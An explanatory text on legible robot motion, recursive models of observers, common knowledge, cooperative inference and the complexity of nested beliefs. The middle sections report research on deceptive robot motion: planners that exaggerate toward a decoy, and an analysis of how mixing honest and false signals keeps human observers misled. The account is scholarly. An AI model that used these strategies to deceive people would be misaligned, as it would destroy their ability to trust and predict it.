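An observer has reason to suspect a signal only if actors move differently when they want to be understood. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Showing versus Doing*, with people as the actors. Participants moved across a grid to one of three marked goals. Half were paid for reaching the goal. The others were told to show a partner where it was, and their pay depended on how well the partner did after watching their moves. For two of the goals, some routes ruled out the alternatives sooner than others. For instance, participants could reach one goal by going right and then up, or up and then right, but the first route shared more moves with the way to another goal.

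The analysis included 59 of the 60 participants. Those who were showing took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task. The showing group took it more often even though arriving at the goal would have made the goal clear anyway.

The difference is reliable but fairly small. People who weren't trying to show anything still took the revealing route about a third of the time, because it was one of the available routes. An observer who sees one revealing route should therefore raise the probability that the person is trying to show something from 50% only to about 63%. A right curve has a similar effect in the three-goal example.

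For the third goal in the experiment, the model of a legible actor predicted no difference in how the two groups would move, but the people who were showing swerved more. They changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the other group. *Showing versus Doing* suggests that they may have been trying to show that they were heading "directly" for the goal. If that is right, human actors use signals that an observer with the standard model of a legible actor would mistake for noise.

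The same model predicts that when extra steps carry almost no penalty, an actor will sometimes loop, repeating a move that points toward the goal. Royka and colleagues found that repetition helps make people see a movement as communicative. They propose that people expect a communicative movement to show quickly that it has no physical purpose. They call a movement "rare" if someone pursuing a physical goal would be unlikely to make it. A thumbs-up is rare, whereas walking round a puddle the observer can't see is inefficient but not rare, because people with ordinary goals often make such detours.

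In the first experiment, participants rated 23 paths. The further a path departed from the shortest one, the more communicative they thought it was, with a correlation of 0.80 in the original and 0.87 in a replication. In a second experiment, ratings rose with the number of times the point repeated its movement. Later experiments used videos of a woman moving her hands, for example as if to wipe them. Participants were more confident that she was communicating when she made the movement in an odd place or made it three times. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, made the same kinds of judgement, which suggests that the inference doesn't depend on one culture's gestures.

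People might choose "communicating" in these ratings only because they can't think of another explanation. To check, Royka and colleagues showed other participants the same paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, and asked them to explain what the person was doing and say how hard the explanation was to find. The more unusual paths weren't reliably harder to explain, so people seem to choose communication because it is a better explanation, even when others are available. But the experimenters had raised the possibility of communication by asking about it, and someone watching a robot may never think of it.

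A computer model of the theory estimated how likely each complete path was to have a physical goal, and its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.77. But it rated one group of paths as more communicative than people did. These paths wandered inefficiently but stayed headed toward one part of the space, so at first they looked like an ordinary trip. A legible reach is a somewhat similar detour. It heads toward one side from the start and ends with the bottle in the robot's hand, so it never appears to lack a physical purpose. If the finding carries over, people are relatively unlikely to recognise a legible reach as a signal, and many would interpret it more or less as O0 does.

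*Communication in Action* tests this with both models and people. Ho and colleagues gave their uncertain observer model the routes that people had taken across the coloured grid, some just to do the task and others to show which tiles were safe. The model assigned a higher probability to an intention to inform for the second kind of route. The estimated effect was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the routes contained some evidence of their purpose, but not much. The effect was 0.17 in a second task, where certain tiles made the player jump forward. People had to show whether these tiles were "strong", with a jump of two squares three quarters of the time, or "weak", with a jump of two squares only a quarter of the time.

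The human observers in these experiments didn't have to work out the motive, because the experimenters either told them that the person was trying to communicate or said nothing about it. With the coloured tiles, telling them helped a little. With the jumping tiles, 320 people watched 80 players over 16 rounds each, and telling them made no detectable difference to how often they were right. Watching a player who really was trying to show something multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 2.31. Ho and colleagues suggest that with only two possible answers, the observer's interpretation may have had little to add. If so, knowing a robot's motive would matter less to its user when there are two candidate bottles than when there are eight.

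Ho and colleagues also use their model to explain an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012) on telling a lesson from a mistake. Each child watched an experimenter tidy up, and a wooden block landed on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Some children saw him drop the block and say "Oops!", others saw him place it there deliberately without addressing them, and others heard him say "Look, watch this" before placing it. All the children then got blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips than the others. Those who had seen the block dropped and those who had seen it placed without being addressed did not detectably differ. It seems the children had to think the action was meant for them, not just that it was deliberate. A person might likewise see that a robot's swing is deliberate without thinking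 it has anything to do with her.

These children could rely on words. McEllin, Sebanz and Knoblich (2018), in *Identifying others' informative intentions from movement kinematics*, asked whether people can recognise an intention to inform from the details of a movement alone. Earlier research had shown that people move differently when they want to inform someone, and that the differences depend on their purpose in informing. Participants watched animations, made only of points of light, of someone playing a virtual xylophone. They used both the shape and the timing of the movements to distinguish ordinary playing from playing meant to inform, and to distinguish one informative purpose from another.

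Points of light on a blank background make such details easy to notice. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius showed 30 adults more natural scenes, in which someone grasped an object either to drink or to put it somewhere, and found only weak evidence that people could tell the two apart (*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, 2021). The study tested ordinary intentions, not intentions to inform, but it gives some reason to doubt that someone in a busy kitchen would notice a subtle signal in how an arm moves.

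### The legible planner in reverse

A planner that can estimate what an observer will infer can also make her infer the wrong thing. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the observer model from legible planning and reversed the aim. Their planner looks for the path that gives the true goal as little probability as possible over the whole motion:

$$\min_\xi \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

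With two bottles, this means making the wrong bottle look as likely as possible. The arm exaggerates its motion toward the decoy and turns to the real target late. Other formulas for deception keep the two probabilities as close together as possible, so that the path runs between the bottles until the end, or make the arm alternate between pointing to one bottle and the other.

These strategies came from people. Six volunteers and a professional animator drew misleading paths for a simple robot on a screen, and 67% of the volunteers' paths exaggerated toward the wrong goal. In a later study with 313 participants, exaggeration misled observers the most, followed by the path between the goals. Many people who saw that middle path were very confident that the robot was "clearly" going to one side, when it was moving straight down the middle.

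The strategy also worked with a real arm in a study with 120 people. Those who were misled reasoned much as O0 does. They said that the swing to the left would be inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm then turned toward it, some of them thought of a hidden constraint. One wrote that the robot was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". So people can mistake a bluff for a mechanical necessity even as the arm's movement reveals its real target.

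A bluff, like the handkerchief in Grice's example, works only if nobody sees through it. An observer who recognises that the robot is bending its path to inform her becomes more confident of the right answer, but if she recognises that it is trying to fool her, she discounts the bend or reads it the opposite way. When Dragan and colleagues asked six people to mislead a watcher with their own arms, one reached for the decoy in the normal way, reasoning that an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious.

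### What happened once people knew

Dragan and colleagues had 12 participants play a game against the robot arm to find out whether people would notice the deception. The player had to guess which of two bottles the arm was reaching for and grab that bottle first. The arm reached directly in two practice rounds, then exaggerated its motion toward the wrong bottle in the round that counted.

Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three others thought it had to move that way, for example because "it had to stretch its arm out". The remaining two thought a programmer had designed the misleading motion by hand. Dragan and colleagues reasonably count these two as seeing no intention in the robot, but both still recognised that someone had meant the motion to mislead.

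After the misleading round, players rated the robot as less trustworthy and more skilled as an adversary. Trust seemed to fall more among those who thought the deception was intentional, but with groups of seven and five this is only weak evidence. One player's trust didn't fall, because the robot hadn't broken any rules. Others agreed that it had followed the rules but said they trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

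These ratings are about the robot, and a person can distrust a robot and still believe what its motion suggests. A further study measured that belief directly. Over six rounds, 51 people watched a simple robot on a screen, guessed its goal halfway through and then saw where it went. For one group, the robot always exaggerated its motion toward the wrong goal. This misled everyone in the first round, but fewer and fewer people as the rounds went on. By the sixth round, the exaggerated path misled significantly fewer people than the path between the goals, which had misled only about 40% at the start.

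With a third group, the robot misled people in rounds one, two, four and six and moved legibly in rounds three and five. This group made the most wrong guesses overall, and in the last round they still tended to believe the motion. By then the robot had misled them in three rounds out of five, so they would have done slightly better by guessing the opposite. People learned to discount a robot that always lied, but six rounds weren't enough for them to stop believing one that was sometimes honest. Dragan and colleagues expect that belief in the motion would fall to about half over many more rounds, but they didn't test this.

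People can also see a bluff where there is none. When Dragan tested a helpful robot for her thesis, one participant said the robot had "tricked" her. Its motion was erratic, but the planner in that condition did not take observers into account.

### Why diverging interests make a signal less informative

The mix of lies and honest signals came from a small zero-sum game that Dragan and colleagues set up. The robot has one of two possible goals. It can point to its true goal or to the other one, and the observer can believe the motion or guess the opposite.

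| | Robot points to its true goal | Robot points to the other goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She believes the motion | She wins 1, robot loses 1 | She loses 1, robot wins 1 |
| She guesses the opposite | She loses 1, robot wins 1 | She wins 1, robot loses 1 |

If the robot points to its true goal more than half the time, she does best by always believing it, but then the robot would do better by always lying. If it lies more than half the time, she does best by always guessing the opposite, and then the robot would do better by being honest. The strategies are stable only when the robot is honest exactly half the time, at random, and she believes it half the time. A swing to the right is then equally likely for both goals, so seeing one doesn't help her guess the goal.

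In information theory, the answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit. An observer gets the whole bit from the motion of a robot that is always honest, 0.53 bits if it is honest 90% of the time, and 0.19 bits at 75%. At 50% she learns nothing from the motion, which is the best outcome for a robot that is her opponent. If the robot always lies, she gets the full bit once she notices, which is why the group that saw the same lie every time could catch on.

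If the robot instead wins whenever she guesses correctly, it gains nothing by lying, and it is stable for the robot to move honestly and for her to believe it. In many real cases, their interests overlap only partly. Suppose the robot is on her side on 80% of trips and against her on the rest, and she can't tell which is which. It can lie on every hostile trip and she should still believe its motion, because the honest trips make the motion right 80% of the time. If the robot is against her on more than half the trips, lying on all of them would teach her to guess the opposite. It therefore has to mix in some honest signals, and its motion again doesn't help her guess.

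In the three-goal example, a single motion does little to help the observer decide whether the robot is trying to inform or mislead her. The misleading robot in this example weights each motion by the square of the probability that O0 would give to the wrong goals. The table shows how often each kind of robot curves right.

| Kind of robot | Going left | Going to the centre | Going right | Average |
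| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Legible | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Erratic | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Misleading | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The averages for the last three are nearly the same. When she sees a right curve, she can become more confident that the robot isn't literal, but she learns almost nothing about whether it is helping her, fooling her or just erratic. How she interprets the curve therefore depends on what she already believed about the robot. If she is sure that it is helpful, a right curve gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.75. This falls to 0.68 if she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the robot is misleading her, and to 0.43 at even odds. If she thinks a bluff is about twice as likely as an honest signal, the curve is no evidence for the right-hand goal, and if she thinks a bluff is even more likely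 than that, the curve is evidence against it.

Where the robot ends up is much better evidence. On its way to the right-hand goal, the legible robot curves right about six times as often as the misleading one, so a single completed trip can shift the odds considerably. But she has to act before the trip is over, and an opponent that knows the same odds can be honest for a few trips before misleading her.

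Before the first trip ends, the observer has to rely on what she knows about the robot's interests. A robot that clears the table with her gains nothing if she reaches for the wrong bottle, but one that plays against her does. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the same models of the observer for legibility and for deception, and describes planning that hides a robot's goal from one observer while making it clear to another. Someone watching such a robot would need to know whether it is showing her its goal or hiding it from her.

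## Where does the chain of "I know that you know" stop?

Engineers who learn that users interpret a bent path as a signal can build a planner that allows for this. The new planner, which produces a robot we can call A2, chooses motions for their effect on the pragmatic observer O1 rather than the literal observer O0, as the old planner did. A user who finds out about the new planner will assume she is watching A2, which makes her an O2, and the engineers can then plan for her. Each step makes sense given the one before, and the formulas set no limit on the number of steps.

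The three-goal example shows what each extra level does. With a power of 2, A2 curves right on 94% of its trips to the right-hand goal, compared with 73% for A1. On trips to the centre it goes straight 88% of the time, compared with 67%. An observer who expects this draws stronger conclusions:

| Belief | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Right" after a right curve | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.995 |
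| "Centre" after a straight path | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The robot's path is the same in every column. The observer becomes more confident only because she assumes more about how the robot chose that path. If the robot is really an A1, it is heading for the right-hand goal 75% of the time when it curves right, so an O2 who gives that goal a 93% probability is overconfident.

### A signal that is out in the open

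Philosophers ran into the same regress when they tried to say what it takes to tell somebody something. Grice required that the audience come to believe something partly by recognising that the speaker intends them to believe it. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, describes a man who meets this condition and still isn't telling anyone anything. The man plants fake evidence for some claim where his neighbour is bound to see it. He knows his neighbour is watching him do it, but the neighbour doesn't know that he knows. The man expects his neighbour to see that the evidence is fake, and to reason that he wouldn't want anyone to believe the claim unless it were true. So the neighbour comes to believe the claim by recognising the man's intention, as Grice requires. But the neighbour thinks he has discovered a trick, not that the man has told him something.

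Strawson concludes that a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise that he wants his first intention recognised. Strawson leaves open whether even this is enough.

A2 and O1 are much like the man and his neighbour. O1 believes that the robot arm is bending its path to influence a literal observer, and that she has seen through this. She doesn't know that A2's plan relies on her seeing through it. To meet Strawson's condition, the robot would have to plan for O2, who does know this. But O2 doesn't know that the robot is planning for her, so the same problem recurs one level up.

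Schiffer's *Meaning* (1972) introduced "mutual knowledge" between speaker and hearer to deal with such cases. Each knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Most writers now call this common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses "mutual knowledge" for something much weaker, a fact that everyone knows. In its example, every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. If one of them says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

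A finite mind seems unable to check an endless list of conditions. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* presents this as a paradox, arguing that speakers would have to check infinitely many facts before using a phrase like "that animal", yet they choose such phrases within seconds.

### Why a hundred levels may not be enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a long chain sometimes doesn't do as well as an endless one. Two players, named Lizzi and Joanna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, each choose A or B. With probability 0.51, they are in a situation where both do best to choose A. Otherwise, they would do better if both chose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than they could have gained by both choosing it.

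Only Lizzi finds out which situation they are in. If B is the better choice, her computer automatically sends Joanna's a message. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and this goes on until a message gets lost. If one message in a hundred gets lost, the computers will send about a hundred on average. Each message that arrives adds a level to what the players know about each other's knowledge.

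Suppose Joanna receives nothing. Either the situation calls for A, with probability 0.51, or it calls for B and the first message got lost, with probability 0.0049. She therefore chooses A. Now suppose Lizzi has sent the first message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, in which case Joanna will choose A, or the confirmation did. It is slightly more likely that her message got lost, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. Joanna is therefore more likely than not to choose A, so Lizzi has to choose A too. Joanna faces the same problem if she has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back. The argument repeats at every level, so the players never choose B, however many messages get through.

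*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* argues that the trouble comes from how the players communicate. When a mediator informs both players in the same way and messages rarely fail, the players can agree on the riskier but better action without a long chain of knowledge.

Uncertainty about the number of levels matters less in legible motion than in Rubinstein's game. His argument starts with a player who will certainly choose A, and her caution spreads to every level above. The observer's chain starts with O0, who already leans toward the right-hand goal after the robot curves right, so an observer can act on the curve without knowing how many levels the robot's planner uses.

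The logician Jon Barwise compared three accounts of common knowledge (the endless list, a fixed point, and an environment that both parties share) and found that no two are equivalent. He thought the fixed point gave the best analysis of the concept, while the shared environment helped explain how people use common knowledge. The ways of ending the robot's regress fall into roughly the same three groups, except that in practice the list has to stop somewhere.

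### Carrying on until nothing changes

At a fixed point, the actor's way of choosing motions is right for the observer's way of interpreting them, and vice versa. Adding another level of "I know that you know" changes neither, so the number of levels no longer matters. Fisac and colleagues' equilibrium between a teacher and a robot is a fixed point of this kind.

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) finds such a point by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the shared table. The proof that this process converges uses the product of the entries along one diagonal of the table. Each rescaling raises that product or leaves it unchanged, and the product can't exceed one, so it must converge. At that point the actor and the observer have the same table, in which every row and column adds up to one.

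The result can be perfect communication, even when the signals start out ambiguous. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) gives a small example in which one piece of data fits two ideas, but a teacher has a better way to convey the second. A learner who knows this takes the ambiguous piece to mean the first. Wang and colleagues get a similar result for number words. If "two" can also be true of three apples, a listener who reasons one step recovers the right number with an average probability of 0.5, while a pair who reach the fixed point always understand each other.

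With motion, nearly everything in the starting table is possible, and the outcome then depends on the exponent in the legible actor's rule. The next table shows the belief in "right" after a curve to the right.

| Power | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Fixed point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 at every level | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1 at every level | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
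| 2 at every level | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 2 at the first level, 1 afterwards | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the third row, each new robot squares the observer's beliefs again, so small differences grow until the observer is all but certain. The last row follows Wang and colleagues' formula, which raises the table to the power once and then only rescales it, so the levels after O1 add little. The certainty at the top of the chain therefore comes from a modelling choice about how each further level behaves.

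*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) proves that deeper recursion can make communication worse, although many researchers had assumed it could only help. Each step increases a weighted sum of how well the listener understands and how random the speaker's choices are. The listener's steps never reduce understanding, but a speaker's step may reduce it in exchange for more randomness. The result depends on the power to which the speaker model raises the listener's probabilities. If meanings are equally likely, signals take no effort and there are as many signals as meanings, the recursion favours a listener who learns nothing when this power is below one and a listener who understands everything when it is above one. In a simulation with three meanings, understanding fell with depth at a power of 0.9 and rose at 1.2. The standard model also matched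 people's answers in a reference game best after a single round.

Reasoning to a fixed point settles the number of levels, but both parties still have to start from the same table. Wang and colleagues show that small differences between the two copies lead to small differences in the result. In simulations with tables of 100 rows and 100 columns, they changed 3% of the entries in one party's copy. Pairs that reasoned to the fixed point communicated better than pairs that reasoned for one step, even as the changes got larger. A high power removes this protection, because if the two copies favour different pairings of signals and meanings, both parties become certain of incompatible answers.

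Adding more rounds of communication does not help either. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) models a teacher and a learner over many rounds, but it treats the learner's initial beliefs as common knowledge. For a robot arm, this shared knowledge would have to include every motion the arm could have made and how natural each one is for every goal, which few users know. The calculation no longer includes the infinite chain, but it still assumes common knowledge.

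### Stopping after one round

The alternative is to fix the number of levels in advance. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) propose that people do something like this. In their theory, a person's sophistication limits how many levels she can reason through, and another level is worth the effort only if it adds enough confidence. Engineers would have to be careful with the second rule, because in the three-goal example confidence grows with depth without any new evidence.

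*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives conditions under which two partners need only one round. The roles are swapped in this case, so a person acts, and a robot works out what she wants and helps. The paper builds up four models.

- H0 is a person who acts as if she were working alone.
- R1 is a robot that takes the person for H0, updates its belief about her goal, and usually picks the most helpful response.
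- H2 is a person who predicts how R1 would respond to each of her actions, and favours the one with the best joint result.
- R3 is a robot that takes the person for H2.

These correspond to A0, O0, A1 and O1, except that H2 cares about what the robot will do as well as what it will believe.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Only she knows which. She places the next block and the robot places the last.

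If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can start with either position, so R1 expects her to choose the side half the time. Let $b$ be R1's initial belief that she wants the wide shape. After she puts a block at the side, this becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes she never makes a mistake. If $b$ is 0.20, placing her block at the side raises it only to 0.33. R1 still considers the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top, R1 becomes certain she wants the tall shape. So when $b$ is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape can't get R1 to build it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

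H2 breaks the tie between the two ways of starting the tall shape. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. In this example, $b$ is again 0.20 and R1 has a rationality coefficient of 1, so it sometimes chooses the wrong move. After a block at the side, R1 adds a second one there 34% of the time, which spoils the tall shape. After a block on top, it is sure of the shape and makes the wrong move only 12% of the time. A person who wants the tall shape therefore expects 1.76 points if she starts on top and 1.32 if she starts at the side. R3 can work this out too, so when it sees a block at the side, it infers that she wants the wide shape. It is certain of this if she always picks the better action.

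All of this depends on slips by R1, a robot that exists only in H2's calculation. If R1 never slipped, both first moves would earn the same number of points whichever shape she wanted, and R3 would learn nothing from her choice. The difference in points between the moves shrinks exponentially as R1 becomes more reliable. If the person's coefficient is 5, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape from 0.20 to 0.71 when R1's coefficient is 1, but only to 0.202 when it is 10. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's theorem avoids the problem by taking the limit of a perfectly rational person, who acts on even the smallest difference.

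A real user won't do this calculation, but she may still start the tall shape on top because that is the obvious way to show what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the convention to a focal point, a solution people settle on because it stands out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store and both head for an obvious place to meet.

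The theorem has two conditions. For every goal, there must be an action that H2 would choose for that goal and no other, and taking it must still let the partners do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Under these conditions, H2 and R3 are the best possible pair, and a fifth or sixth model would not improve the result. This is because the action reveals the goal at once without lowering the payoff, so the partners do as well as fully informed partners could. No strategy can beat that, and since they share the same payoff, neither has a reason to change. The theorem doesn't apply if one action is best for several goals.

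### When showing the goal has a price

Legible motion usually fails the condition that the signal require no extra effort. If the person already knew which bottle the arm was reaching for, the arm would do best to go straight there, so any detour for her benefit is extra effort. But some routes in *Showing versus Doing* were more revealing than others of the same length, and a robot heading for the middle of three goals can signal this by going straight.

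One round may still be enough when signalling takes effort, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The three-goal example shows how one round can fall short. Suppose the robot always picks the motion with the highest score. The score is the natural logarithm of the observer's belief in the true goal, minus the motion's effort. Going straight takes no effort, so a curve with an effort of 1 is worthwhile only if it multiplies her belief by more than about 2.7.

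Suppose a curve has an effort of 0.5. A robot that is heading right and planning for O0 scores −1.01 for curving right and −1.20 for going straight, so it curves. Likewise, a robot heading left curves left, and one heading for the centre goes straight. One round is therefore enough for O1 to tell the three goals apart with certainty, even though curving takes effort.

With an effort of 1, the right curve scores −1.51, and the robot goes straight wherever it is heading. O1 learns nothing from this, so she gives each goal a probability of one in three. But if she saw a right curve, she would take it as a sign of the right-hand goal, because a robot going there comes closest to choosing that curve. A2 plans for her and scores the curve at −1 and going straight at −1.10, so it curves.

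With an effort of 1.25, A2 and every robot after it also go straight. If the robot and the observer had agreed on curves for the side goals, the average score would be −0.83 instead of −1.10. They can't reach that agreement through nested reasoning from a literal starting point, however many levels they add. Someone would have to tell the observer what the curves mean and program the robot to rely on the observer knowing this.

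### From "you and I" to "we"

Two people carrying a table through a door seem to think about how they will get it through together, rather than what each thinks the other thinks. *The SocialAI School* (2023), summarizing the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, traces the ability to think this way to about nine months of age, when children begin to see themselves and a partner as a "we" with a joint goal while still keeping track of their separate roles.

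*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) describes a model of this kind called the Imagined We. Each partner represents a single joint mind:

$$P(\text{mind}_{we}) = p(b_{we})\,p(d_{we})\,p(i_{we} \mid b_{we}, d_{we})$$

The terms stand for joint beliefs, joint desires, and the joint intentions that follow from them. A person clearing a table with a robot could use such a model to work out which bottles the two of them should move and who should take each. She could interpret the robot's bend to the right as its part in their plan, without asking what it expects her to think.

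This method avoids starting the chain at all. But each partner imagines the "we" separately, and the method works only as long as the two versions match. The partners' actions can bring their versions back into line. If the robot's version includes a rule that curves are signals and the person's doesn't, though, the arm may finish several reaches before either has any evidence of the difference.

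*Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to pointing. In its example, a young hunter sees a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When an experienced hunter points to the same stick, the young hunter realises that it is a trace of their prey. He has seen nothing new, but they are now both looking at the stick, and he knows that she thinks it matters.

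In one simulation, hunters looked for a monster in one of three places. Smell was an unreliable clue, with an 85% chance of a stench near the monster and a 15% chance elsewhere. A guide who knew where the monster was could only choose whether to point to a stench that the hunter had already noticed. She predicted what he would do from his beliefs and judged the result by her own. Hunters who assumed she chose this way earned more on average than hunters who ignored her pointing or treated it as a second whiff of the same stench. The benefit therefore didn't come just from counting the evidence twice.

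Jiang and colleagues detected no benefit from pointing when the cost of moving was very low or very high, and they take this as a sign that pointing helps only when there is something to help with. That is plausible, but they found no reliable evidence in their overall test that the benefit depended on the cost of moving.

Some nesting remains even here. The guide works out how her pointing would affect a hunter's beliefs, and the hunter reasons backwards from her choice, just as O1 does. Tomasello's account also includes such a step, since understanding a pointing gesture means working out what "you intend for me to think". Joint perception gives the partners a common starting point, so they needn't ask whether they both noticed the stench or whether the gesture was a signal.

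A robot's reach doesn't provide that starting point by itself. Pointing only serves to show somebody something, but a bent reach also picks up a bottle. The person and the robot may therefore both see the arm without it being common knowledge that the bend is a message. If the robot announced at the start that it would curve toward whichever side it was heading for, the meaning of a curve would be common knowledge. The person would still need one step of inference to work out that a straight path means the middle.

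## How hard is it to compute nested beliefs?

A robot arm that plans for the pragmatic observer O1, or for an observer several levels above her, has to finish the calculation before it starts to move. In the three-goal example, each further level takes only a few dozen sums, despite the reputation of nested beliefs for being hopelessly hard to compute. So few are needed because the person and the robot agree about everything except the goal. The amount of calculation rises steeply once each is unsure what the other believes.

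### One table, many levels

If the robot and the observer start with the same goal probabilities and motion costs, and this is common knowledge, all the reasoning takes place in one shared table of goals by motions. Further levels of nesting rescale the entries but don't enlarge the table. With eight bottles and 1,000 candidate paths, the table has 8,000 entries. A hundred levels, each covering both the robot and the observer, would change each entry about 200 times. A laptop can do those 1.6 million updates in under a second.

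The number of possible motions is a bigger problem than the number of levels of belief. With four possible directions at each step, there are about 1.1 × 10¹² paths of 20 steps. The literal observer's formula compares only the most efficient routes to each goal, so it can be computed without listing every path. The pragmatic observer's inference depends on what else the robot could have done, which makes listing the paths harder to avoid. If the robot always takes the most legible path, she needs only one path per goal, but finding each one is a separate planning problem.

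### When the starting beliefs are private

Suppose the person may have overheard which goal the robot is heading for, in the version of the three-goal example where a curve has an effort of 0.5 and the robot picks the highest-scoring motion. If she starts with no idea, a robot heading right should curve, because this raises O0's belief in the right-hand goal from 0.30 to 0.60. If she already gives that goal 0.80 and the others 0.10 each, her belief in it will be 0.77 after a straight path and 0.92 after a curve. The robot then goes straight, because the gain from curving is too small to justify the effort.

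The observer can misread a straight path if she doesn't know what the robot thinks she believed at the start. For example, she may have favoured the goal on the right, which was the correct one, but think the robot assumes she has no idea which goal it is heading for. She will then reason that a robot heading for the goal on the right would have curved, and she will rule that goal out.

A count shows how quickly such beliefs multiply. If probabilities come in tenths, a belief about three goals is a way of sharing out ten tenths among three options, and there are 66 of these. A robot that is unsure which of the 66 she holds needs a probability for each of them. If those probabilities also come in tenths, the number of beliefs it could have about her belief is

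$$\binom{75}{10} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{11}$$

One level further up, there are about 4 × 10¹¹² possible beliefs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That assumes probabilities are limited to steps of a tenth, which is a coarse scale. With exact probabilities, even the first level has infinitely many possible beliefs.

Most models avoid this by assuming that the starting beliefs are common knowledge. For example, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let both partners know the initial probabilities, so either can calculate what the robot believes after each of the person's actions. All the beliefs about that belief then reduce to a single belief that both partners know.

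### What makes planning for two harder than planning for one

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. A computer can solve a problem in the class P in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For a problem in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take longer. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount but sets no limit on time. NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time for the check, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. These classes describe the worst case, so a particular robot may face a much easier problem.

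An agent that can't see the whole state of the world faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It keeps a probability for each possible state and uses these probabilities to choose its actions. Deciding whether it can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete.

In a decentralised POMDP, several agents work for the same reward, but each sees different things and acts on its own. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in 2000 that the same question is then NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP-complete problems provably take more than polynomial time, which nobody has proved for PSPACE-complete problems. Each agent's best action depends on what the other has seen, so the planner has to choose their two complete plans together. If each agent has two actions and can observe two things at each step, a five-step plan must give an action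 for each of 31 observation histories. That makes about two billion plans per agent and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans.

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (2005), one agent treats the other's beliefs as part of the hidden state. The agent can therefore be unsure what the other believes about the world, about the agent, and about the agent's beliefs. To keep the problem finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the nesting at a fixed level. Each level adds its own uncertainty, so the computation grows quickly with depth. If the agent considers $M$ possible models of the other at each level, $l$ levels require solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With 66 models, that is 4,356 for two levels and 287,496 for three.

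### Planning for an observer is hard even without deep nesting

In observer-aware planning, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021, a robot's reward depends partly on what an onlooker believes about it, such as which goal it has. They proved that deciding whether the robot can achieve a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to onlookers who see only part of what the robot does, and proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete if calculating the reward doesn't take too much memory. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can search the tree of possible outcomes one branch at a time, without storing the whole tree.

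The observer in these models is a literal one (O0), so even planning for this observer is hard in the worst case. An observer who believes the robot is trying to be legible would have to solve such a planning problem for every goal to know what to expect.

Observer-aware planning also rules out a common way of saving time. In an ordinary POMDP, similar beliefs have similar values, so a program can reuse its results for one belief for similar ones. In observer-aware planning, the value can change abruptly between similar beliefs. Lepers and colleagues therefore had their program store results for each belief separately, and they gave it up to an hour for each small maze.

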